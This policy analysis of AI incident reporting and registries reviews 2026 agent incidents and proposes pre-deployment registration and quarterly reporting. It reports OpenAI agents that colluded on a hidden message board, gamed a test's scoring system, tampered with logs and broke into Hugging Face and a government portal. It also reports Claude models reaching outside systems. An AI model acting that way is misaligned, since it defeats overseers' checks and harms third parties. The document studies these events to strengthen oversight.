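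Slow detection can let an incident recur. If Anthropic had caught the first visa application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

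The Medicare case is the clearest failure to give notice, because OpenAI had a written record of the incident for at least four weeks before it told the agency. The government was largely responsible for the 14 days that followed. An email to a named security official that called the event an "incident" rather than a "vulnerability" would probably have been passed on faster.

### How the legal definitions apply

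None of these events clearly met the threshold in California's law, and the New York and Illinois reporting duties had not yet begun. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about every agent breakout through November. The table applies three definitions to the known facts.

| Case | California: critical safety incident | EU: serious incident | US voluntary practices: control incident |
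|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Gemini | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| Police tip | No | No | Probably, if "significant" |

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the law's four categories. The damage was also far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion that define a catastrophic risk.

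It is harder to decide whether the incident fits the category for models that deceive their developer. Outside investigators found that the agents had tried to trick the test's scoring system and tamper with logs. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but this was a test of hacking ability, so the exclusion may not apply. The deception must also have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it did is open to debate, though OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The officials' reading is defensible, but another state could reasonably have interpreted the same wording differently.

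OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It is disputed whether the company had to, because the breach caused no death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta point out that European Commission guidance says serious incidents can include cybersecurity breaches, but that the guidance is not binding.

Sources also differ on what the AI Office did next. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The later report is more specific about the legal step, so a formal investigation had probably not begun by then. Fischer and Presta may have been referring to the Commission's questions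 to the companies in October.

The voluntary US definition of a control incident covers more of these cases because it does not require harm. The visa applications fit it well, as Hoefer argues, since the model left a practice environment for a live government system. It is debatable whether Gemini's actions were "uninstructed", because its operator had told it to attack targets and the contractor's mistake put real companies within reach. The agencies did not publish the definition until October, after all these events.

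Criminal law was not much use either. The main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, and Fischer and Presta note that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself.

### What OpenAI's report and METR's investigation made checkable

In its first statement about Hugging Face, on 21 July, OpenAI did not say what data its agents had accessed, how long they had access or which software was vulnerable, as The Record pointed out. OpenAI described its findings at that point as preliminary. It published its full technical report 36 days later, with a dated timeline that Hugging Face could compare with its own logs. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account.

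Readers can also use some of the figures to test OpenAI's explanation. The company blamed the breach partly on tasks that its models could not solve but would not give up on. Its models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board during the incident. That supports the explanation, although agents stuck on a task also had more time to find the message board.

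OpenAI's report was unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of the missed warnings on it. Platformer observed that nothing had required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at the company in July and August and published a 91-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes its findings. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used the message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on any task in the test, and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

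This investigation made OpenAI's account of the agents' behavior much more credible because people outside the company had examined the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reposted by beSpacific, states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers of Anthropic's heavily redacted research on AI progress had less information with which to judge it.

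OpenAI limited the inquiry mainly by defining the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the weeks in May and June when staff first saw warning signs, and most of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigators focused mostly on this period, so they could verify what happened then but not whether similar things happened at other times. GovAI describes such voluntary investigations as useful but too limited to answer some important questions.

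### What Anthropic's reviews made checkable

In its September review of the four cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems, Anthropic gave the size of each search and admitted that the first had missed a case from January. Anthropic found that case about seven months after it happened. The wider search found no others "of similar or worse severity".

The false police tip and all 20 visa applications had already happened when Anthropic made this statement, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that there was nothing more to report. The statement was still accurate if those cases were less severe, as the company maintains. But Anthropic alone set the threshold for severity, and an outsider could not have known how many cases fell below it.

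Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described these lesser cases in four groups. Some involved models running commands on outside servers or getting around restrictions on paid data. The company said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

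The October report did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers can't ask the organizations for their side. In the case of the police tip, once the Philadelphia department identified itself, the public had the exact date, the spam flag and a second opinion on how well Anthropic had handled it.

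Companies can also leave questions unanswered. After Anthropic replied to an August letter about the cybersecurity cases, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar published a second letter that repeated one of the questions. The question was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone had collected and reviewed network logs. The answer would help show whether the long detection delay happened because records were missing or because nobody read them.

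### Whether anyone could detect a withheld case

AI companies publish no list of agent tests or training runs comparable to the clinical trial registry, so outsiders cannot detect a withheld incident by looking for tests or runs with missing reports.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. Two weeks later the company published its long summary of the Hugging Face investigation, which does not mention Australia. OpenAI may have left the case out because it had not yet told the agency, which would be a legitimate reason. But even someone who closely read both the summary and the outside investigators' findings would have had no reason to suspect that an agent had also entered a government health portal.

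First counts also tended to grow. OpenAI initially disclosed that its model had reached four Australian government systems in June, but by early October it had notified Australia about a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic's count of cybersecurity cases rose from three to four. Searching old records takes time, so neither increase is evidence of concealment, and an early count is better read as a minimum.

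OpenAI has also published a series of reports on its models' misbehavior. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* counts six. The reports give researchers examples to study and new failures to test for, as entries in an incident database do. But when a company picks which cases to write up, readers can't tell from its reports how many there were in total.

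The affected organizations are the most obvious independent source of information about these incidents, but they do not always detect an incident or recognize that AI was involved. Hugging Face spotted its intruder and recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack. However, Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and Philadelphia police had a spam message with no sign that an AI model had written it. If the developers had stayed silent, the latter two incidents might never have come to light.

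At the October hearing of Australia's parliamentary inquiry, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but the committee had no list of the tests Anthropic had run and no independent search of the transcripts. The company's earlier search for a different kind of incident had missed a case.

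## What would be registered before an AI system is deployed

A company would register an AI deployment by publishing a dated entry, before it had any results, that states what it claims about the system and how it will test the claim. Registration suits clinical trials well because a trial has a start, an end and a treatment that stays the same. A deployed AI system may have no planned end, its developer keeps updating it, and customers put the same model to many uses. The designers of an AI registry therefore have to decide whether each entry covers a model, a version, a use or a specific safety claim.

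### Models, versions, uses and claims

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if they had trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of text), or if it used at least 10¹² parameters at a time. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations would apply to models with special training or proven abilities in dangerous areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

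One model name can cover many versions. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the name could apply to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register a family in one entry, much as the FDA lets drug makers register different strengths of a medicine together. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training computation or data, or did much better on a test of dangerous capabilities. Developers would check every entry twice a year.

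These rules track how capable a model is, but incident rates also depend on what a product lets the model do. If a company let its chatbot issue refunds for the first time without making the model larger, the 20% rule would not require a new entry.

Registering every version would identify exactly what was running. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends recording the precise version, the date of access and the full instructions, because a provider may change a model's behavior without changing its name. Small differences in setup can also matter a great deal. Vaccaro tested 2,430 setups to see whether language models' estimates move toward an arbitrary number shown to them first, as people's do. Depending on the setup, the estimates moved strongly toward the number, did not move, or moved away from it. But registering each version separately would divide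 the records of use so finely that few entries would cover enough use to support a claim about rare incidents.

The EU organizes its database of high-risk AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants. A system's use is closer to where harm occurs, but naming it doesn't give readers a claim that results could confirm or refute.

A company could register only the specific claims it expected to meet, or none. A law could prevent this by requiring at least one claim about the incident rate of every deployment above a certain size or level of risk. Each entry in the register would cover one claim about one use, with a dated list of the versions of the system that ran.

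### An invented example

Orrin is an invented company with invented figures. It sells online shops a customer-service agent, built on a large developer's model, that can change orders and issue refunds. The agent handles 500,000 sessions a week. Orrin registers its claim on 26 February 2027 and launches the agent on 1 March.

| Field | Orrin's entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | Orrin |
| Claim | Fewer than one unauthorized action per million sessions |
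| Definition of incident | Any refund, order change or release of personal data that neither the customer nor the shop authorized, even if staff later reverse it. Blocked attempts count separately, as near misses |
| Exposure measure | All customer sessions, excluding Orrin's own tests |
| Detection | Software scans every session log, and staff review what it flags. Expected to catch one incident in five |
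| Reporting date | 31 October 2027, covering the first 30 weeks of use |
| History of changes | The registry dates and publishes every edit, including changes of model version |

The responsible party should be the company that holds the session logs and controls what the agent can do. In this case that is Orrin, because the model's developer may never see the logs and a small shop may not know how to read them. McKernon and colleagues would instead require the model's developer to register, and businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered.

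Orrin's own tests do not count as exposure, because it could otherwise lower its incident rate by running millions of easy sessions. Vaccaro likewise wants researchers to decide in advance which responses they will exclude, such as refusals or garbled output.

The choice of measure can determine the result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, no better than its earlier o1 model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so this was not outcome switching. But a company that had seen both results could report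 the one that suited it.

Vaccaro would also require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many variants they tried before registering. Otherwise, Orrin could try a dozen definitions of "unauthorized" on early data and register the one that produced the fewest incidents. A company could still lie about its pilot tests, but its false statement would be on record.

Some details, such as exactly what Orrin's monitoring software looks for, could help attackers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee would have to approve each restriction. It would then state publicly what kind of material was withheld, the disclosure level, the names of its members, and a date for reconsidering the decision.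 If outsiders appealed, a committee with at least half its members new to the case would review the decision.

Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but not how they make the drug. Similarly, Orrin could publish the claim, the definition and the number of sessions, but show its detection software only to vetted outsiders. Orrin might prefer to hide the number of sessions from competitors, but nobody could check the claim without that number.

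### How many sessions the claim needs

Suppose the agent runs for *n* sessions without an incident. If every session carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Navaie's paper reports a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, none of which cited an independent check of its own central claim. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 30% for the share of all such papers that cite one. Navaie's method, which works better for small samples, gives 27.8%.

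Orrin needs about 3 million sessions without an incident, or six weeks of use, to show that its incident rate is below one per million sessions. That assumes it notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only one in five, the rate it observes is a fifth of the true rate, so it needs five times as many sessions, which is 15 million, or 30 weeks of use.

Orrin can estimate the share of incidents its monitoring software catches by planting fake ones in its logs. If it plants 50 and the software flags 10, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. At 11%, Orrin would need about 27 million sessions, which would take more than a year. If it planted 500 and the software flagged 100, the low end of the interval would be about 17%, and 18 million sessions would be enough. Fake incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too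 high.

The agent also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing this test. If its true rate were half an incident per million sessions, Orrin would have only a 22% chance of detecting no incidents in 15 million sessions. If Orrin detected one, it would need about 24 million sessions in total to support the claim.

Orrin might then want to keep counting until it had enough sessions. An agent with a true rate of exactly one per million has a 5% chance of passing on the planned date. If Orrin can extend the count to 24 million sessions after detecting one incident, the chance of passing rises to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. Orrin therefore has to register in advance its reporting date and any rule for extending the count.

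The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant and that incidents happen independently. One faulty update could cause hundreds of wrong refunds in an afternoon, and a clean record before the update would be weak evidence about the risk after it.

### Changing the definition midway

Now suppose that Orrin changes its definition of an incident halfway through the 30 weeks. The public history would look like this:

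| Date | Entry in the registry |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2027 | An unauthorized action counts even if staff reverse it |
| 14 June 2027 | Definition changed to exclude actions that staff reverse within 24 hours. Sessions so far: 7.5 million. Incidents detected so far: two, both reversed the same day |
| 31 October 2027 | Results for 15 million sessions. New definition: no incidents. Original definition: three incidents |

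With no recorded incidents and a detection rate of one in five, the upper bound is one per million, which barely supports the claim. Under the original definition, three incidents count and the upper bound rises to about 2.6 per million, so the claim fails. A company that published only its final figures could truthfully report no incidents.

A list of edits alone would not reveal this. The registry would also have to require the number of incidents detected by the date of the change, and results under both the old and new definitions. Even then, somebody would have to compare the versions, as is necessary to catch clinical trial sponsors who switch outcomes.

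Orrin may have had a good reason for the change, since a refund that staff reverse within hours might harm nobody. It could register the new definition as a separate claim, but would have to test that claim on new data. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes and revises personalized content, followed a similar rule. Its researchers fixed the test data, scoring rules and stopping conditions before the formal test. After seeing the test data, they could not use it to improve the system and then present it again as independent evidence.

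Orrin can therefore test the new definition only on the 7.5 million sessions after 14 June. With no incidents in those sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is two per million sessions. Orrin would need another 15 weeks without an incident to support its claim.

### What existing proposals would require

No existing proposal would produce an entry quite like Orrin's, although several contain parts of it. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for testing AI systems, is the closest to trial registration. It has six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analyzing it and reviewing the results. Evaluators register their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase. After the sixth, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

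PREP-Eval is voluntary, and the plan can stay private. Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six cases, including a customer-service agent that they take as far as the registered plan. Orrin could use it to make a test before launch more credible, but it is a guide to running evaluations and doesn't require anyone to count incidents over months of ordinary use.

Hill makes the most demanding proposal in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*. An "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" would require organizations to register new AI products and major updates before release, and to assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects through small pilots, simulations or long-term studies. High-risk systems could launch only if they met predefined thresholds for safety and trust, which makes this part of the proposal more like drug approval than trial registration. In the one-page outline, Hill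 does not define a major update or say who would set the thresholds.

McKernon and colleagues leave licensing and compulsory safety standards out of their proposal because they consider the science of AI evaluation too immature. Developers would have to describe any evaluations they had run, but would not have to run any particular one. They would also have to say which safety indicators they monitor after release, what level triggers a response and what the response would be. Orrin's model supplier, for example, might report that it monitors misuse and suspends accounts above a certain threshold. It would not have to report how often misuse occurred, because the proposal leaves incident reports to a separate database.

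*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models, and covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other details, developers should give the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active and the uncertainty in the results. They should also say what evidence would disprove their conclusions, and whether they registered those criteria in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

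Reed and colleagues applied this standard to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, but none gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions about the model's capabilities. The companies published the reports before the standard existed, so the omission reflects their default practice rather than a rejection of the standard.

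The EU database is the only one of these schemes that is already law. If a system's use makes it high-risk, the provider must register it before putting it on the market. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its market status and, for most systems, its instructions for use. McKernon and colleagues call the database primarily a contact directory. Providers do not have to register an expected incident rate or a measure of exposure.

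The Digital Omnibus nearly made the EU database smaller. A provider can decide that a system used in a high-risk field is not itself high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work before a human makes a decision. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register these systems. EU data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

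*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that the Parliament and the member states kept the duty but simplified what providers must enter. The public can therefore still find systems whose makers have exempted them from the stricter rules. This is useful because an exemption is a kind of safety claim. The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for these uses, so the database will probably have few entries before December 2027. Orrin's agent might never appear in it, since ordinary customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

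| Proposal or rule | Main contents | Timing | Compulsory? | Incident rate in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues | Frontier models, their training, tests and monitoring | Before public access | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues | A test plan, then results and departures from the plan | Before data collection and after analysis | No | No |
| Hill | New products and major updates, with their likely effects | Before release | Yes | Not specified |
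| Navaie | Research plans, all results and reasons for withholding material | Before and after a study | If journals, funders or labs adopt it | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Details of chemical and biological tests | In the model report | No | No |
| EU database | High-risk systems and their purposes | Before sale | Yes | No |

A rule requiring entries like Orrin's could use the EU database's unit of registration, PREP-Eval's time-stamped plan and Navaie's treatment of sensitive details. Lawmakers would have to add the claim, the exposure measure and the share of incidents the company expects to catch.

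### Systems that keep changing

A fair criticism of the medical analogy is that a trial tests one fixed drug, whereas Orrin's agent may run on a different model in September from the one it launched with in March. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, because people can ask it to do almost anything. But trials cannot cover every kind of patient either, and they still produce better evidence than unstructured practice. Navaie aims to let outsiders reconstruct and challenge a safety claim, not to certify that a system is safe.

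A registry can handle changes if the company says in advance how it will treat them. Vaccaro allows studies to change midway if the researchers register the rules for each change before they start. Orrin could register a rule that the count restarts whenever the agent gets a new power, such as access to payment details, but continues when an update changes only the wording of its replies.

Frequent updates limit what Orrin can claim. If it changes the model every eight weeks, each version handles 4 million sessions. That would be enough to support the claim for each version if Orrin caught every incident, but not if it caught only one in five. Orrin could still make a claim about the whole service over 30 weeks, but it should then report incidents by version, because a good average could hide one bad version.

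Another objection is that AI tests are too cheap for registration to matter. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted its benefit for an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Anyone unsure of the result could run the experiment again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more important, because researchers can easily try hundreds of setups and report only one. The objection also does not apply to records of use, since outsiders cannot rerun Orrin's 15 million customer sessions.

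The analogy with drug trials is weakest on comparisons. A drug trial usually assigns patients at random to the drug or an alternative, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the drug. Orrin could use its count to show that its agent stays below a certain rate of mistakes, but not that the agent makes fewer mistakes than human staff. To support that claim, Orrin would also have to register a comparison group, and ideally assign customers to the agent or to staff at random.

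### The burden on small firms

Small firms, like sponsors with few clinical trials, would probably find it hardest to comply. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can take more resources than other approaches, because evaluators have to document the whole process. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory preregistration in AI research, notes that the practice can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have considered these drawbacks generally still recommend it.

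Carro and colleagues reply that much of this work would be necessary anyway and is just done earlier. Planning can also save money, for instance by revealing before an expensive test that it will not produce enough data. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which has said that preregistration speeds up its evaluations. But the institute runs many similar tests, so a firm registering for the first time might not save time.

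The paperwork can be short. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for their much more technical checklist, and Orrin's seven fields would fit on one page. The shops that use the agent would not have to register separately, because Orrin holds the logs and can register for all of them.

For a small firm, the larger problem is having too few sessions. A company with 10,000 sessions a month would need 25 years to reach 3 million. After a year without an incident, even with perfect detection, it could claim only that its incident rate was below about 25 per million. The company would have no better evidence if it stayed unregistered. But small firms could not meet a rule that required every firm to support the same claim as Orrin, so they should be able to register a weaker claim that their data can support.

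Exempting small firms altogether would be riskier. A clinic's agent might handle only a few hundred sessions a month and still be able to change prescriptions. Navaie sets stricter requirements for research claims when more depends on them, from exploratory ideas to claims that justify deployment. A registry could likewise require a basic entry for an agent that only answers questions and a full one for an agent that can move money or affect someone's treatment. A small firm with a high-risk product would still face the full burden, which is harder to avoid because the possible harm does not shrink with the size of the firm.

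## What would be reported after deployment, to whom, and under what penalty

A company with a registered AI system would have two reporting duties once customers were using it. It would report serious incidents and near misses individually and quickly, so that others could respond. It would also report the number of incidents and the amount of use every quarter, even if it had detected no incidents. Frontier AI laws include versions of the first duty but not the second.

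### Why the quarterly results matter

If companies have to report only when something goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell a company with no incidents from one that hides them. Suppose a typical company's monitoring finds a reportable incident once every two years on average. An honest company would then have nothing to report in about 61% of years. If one company in ten hides every incident it finds, the probability that a company is one of these after a year of silence is:

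0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.61) ≈ 0.15

A year without a report raises the suspicion only from 10% to 15%.

Anyone can work out from the registry entry when quarterly results are due. Orrin, the invented company whose agent handles refunds for online shops, might have to file its results for April to June by 30 July. If it doesn't, anyone can see on 31 July that they are overdue. Outsiders find overdue clinical trials in the same way. Orrin could still falsely report a zero, but that would be a specific statement that an auditor could check and a court could punish.

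| Item | Orrin's results for April to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Customer sessions | 6.5 million |
| Incidents detected | None |
| Near misses | 240 blocked attempts |
| Detection test | 500 fake incidents planted, 100 caught |
| Versions | Two, with 4 million and 2.5 million sessions |
| Additions to earlier quarters | One incident from March, found in May |

Readers could use these figures to test Orrin's claim of fewer than one incident per million sessions. With no incidents detected in 6.5 million sessions, the 95% upper bound on the detected rate is about 0.46 per million. But Orrin's software caught only a fifth of the planted incidents, so the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per million, and the quarter's zero count does not by itself support the claim.

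### What to report at once

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies reporting systems by seven features, such as who submits reports, whether the law requires reporting and what the recipient does next. The study covers industries chosen because reporting was already well established, and it does not weigh costs against benefits, so it cannot show that reporting is worthwhile. It is more useful for showing which designs have had problems.

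One hospital study found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. At that ratio, a company with three harmful incidents in a quarter would have up to 900 near misses, too many for a regulator to review individually. The company could therefore report most near misses only as a total in its quarterly results. A near miss would need its own report only if the harm would have required one had it occurred. For example, Orrin would only count a blocked attempt to make a $20 refund, but it would file a report on a blocked attempt to publish every customer's address.

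People disagree about whether to make near-miss reports compulsory. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Companies could choose whether to report near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). GovAI would make near-miss reports compulsory. Its September 2026 policy brief recommends that lawmakers:

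- extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an agent;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbors", which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
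- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Covering training and evaluation would have made the most difference in 2026, because the main agent incidents happened during those stages. It would make sense for the quarterly results to cover them too. A developer could report how many hours its agents ran in tests with a possible route to the internet, and how many times they reached outside systems. GovAI's summary of the seven recommendations does not mention usage figures. A legislature that adopted all seven would learn of more incidents but still could not calculate an incident rate.

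A 72-hour deadline, as in New York, could start when any employee or contractor has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Under that rule, OpenAI would not have gained time when the team that noticed its agents' internet access failed to alert the right people. The first report could be brief, and the company could explain the cause later. The company should also have to tell the affected organization by the same deadline, since a report to a regulator would not have fixed the Medicare portal.

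Customers who notice a fault will rarely tell the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had complained to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a public agency. Orrin's shops would probably hear about wrong refunds first, so they should have to pass complaints on to Orrin.

Exceptions to the definitions also need careful wording. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. An exception for refunds that staff reverse within a day could similarly leave serious incidents unreported if it also covered leaks of personal data, which nobody can reverse.

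Companies would need a single place to file. American cybersecurity reporting has none, and 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It accepts one report of an incident, such as a chemical spill, and passes it to the agencies concerned.

### The FDA's hidden device reports

The FDA's experience with medical devices shows the danger of sending the quarterly results only to a regulator, though that would be simpler. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known malfunctions and injuries in periodic spreadsheets instead of one by one. The spreadsheets did not appear in MAUDE, the public database that doctors use to look up problems with devices.

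Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, which announced the program's end, counts 108 exemptions. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists more than six million hidden records from 1999 to April 2019, but these include follow-up reports on the same events, so there were fewer separate events. More than 350,000 of the reports concerned breast implants, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

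Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, show how misleading the public record became. In 2016, the public database MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went to the FDA without being made public, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

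Few people knew anything was missing. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News he had never heard of the program. A former device company manager said sales staff could show doctors only the public reports, which made an exempt product look safer than its rivals.

Other exemptions let companies combine many injuries alleged in lawsuits into one public report. A single report on pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, listed up to 1,175 injuries in an attached spreadsheet that the public could not see. In February 2019, FDA officials showed an advisory panel 476 adverse events from 2017 for one type of mesh. According to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*, they did not mention the nearly 12,000 lawsuit-related reports that mesh makers had filed that year. The agency said those reports were not detailed enough to be useful.

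The FDA had a good reason to accept summaries. About 15 staff had been reading thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical, and a spreadsheet made it easier to spot a sudden increase. But the summaries did not need to be secret. The agency said the spreadsheets were incompatible with the public database, but in 2017 it began requiring a public report of the total number of events each quarter. It ended the program two years later, after the press investigation. A newer program still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but the summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

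An FDA review of surgical staplers counted 366 deaths, more than 9,000 serious injuries and 32,000 malfunctions, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*. The agency later moved staplers into a higher risk class.

Even with every report public, nobody could calculate how often staplers fail. The FDA warns that rates cannot be calculated from device reports, partly because the reports do not show how often doctors use each device. Rule changes can also look like changes in safety. Medtronic reported 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Readers likewise could not calculate Orrin's incident rate from its incident count without its session count.

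### Who would see what

| Data | Public | Regulator | Accredited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results | Yes, with rounded session counts | Exact figures | Exact figures |
| Reports of serious incidents | Company, system, date and short description | Full report and cause | Full report without personal details |
| Session logs | No | On request | Samples, in a secure setting |
| Detection software and unfixed weaknesses | No | Yes | Only if vetted for security work |

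Researchers would see more than the public so that someone independent could repeat the calculations and check how the company classified its incidents. They would need approval from the regulator, not the company, which could not veto their publications.

**Trade secrets.** Competitors can tell from session counts how popular a product is. Rounding the counts to two significant figures would hide small changes while changing the calculated incident rate by at most about 5%. Companies could keep their detection methods confidential, but not their incident counts, session counts or software versions.

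The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year. Before publishing reports in its device database, it must by law remove trade secrets, patients' personal information and the identity of whoever reported the event. This suggests that removing such details is manageable on a large scale.

**User privacy.** Incident descriptions can identify people, though totals rarely do. If a small clinic's AI agent changed one patient's prescription, neighbors might work out who the patient was. The clinic could publish only the number of incidents and give the regulator both the number and the descriptions. Researchers would work with pseudonymized logs on the regulator's or company's computers and could take away only results.

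**Security.** A description of how an agent got past a safeguard could help attackers. The company could withhold those details until it had fixed the weakness or 90 days had passed, whichever came first, but the incident would still count in the next quarterly results. The regulator could extend the delay only by giving a reason and a new date. California's exemption from public records requests, by contrast, never expires. Extensions may be common because, as Wei and Heim point out, developers cannot fix a model's unsafe behavior as easily as an ordinary software flaw.

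### Whether reporting discourages candor

A reporting law might lead companies to look less hard for incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could "backfire" by producing little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He also said that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to become policy.

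Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. If it has reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements, it has written evidence of this.

Jeanmarie's argument works best for a company that acts on what it finds. If Orrin reports a fault in May, fixes it in June and is sued over a refund in August, the report will probably help its defense. If Orrin leaves the fault in place, the report shows that it knew. Companies cannot be sure in advance which will happen, so even a careful one has some reason to avoid writing things down.

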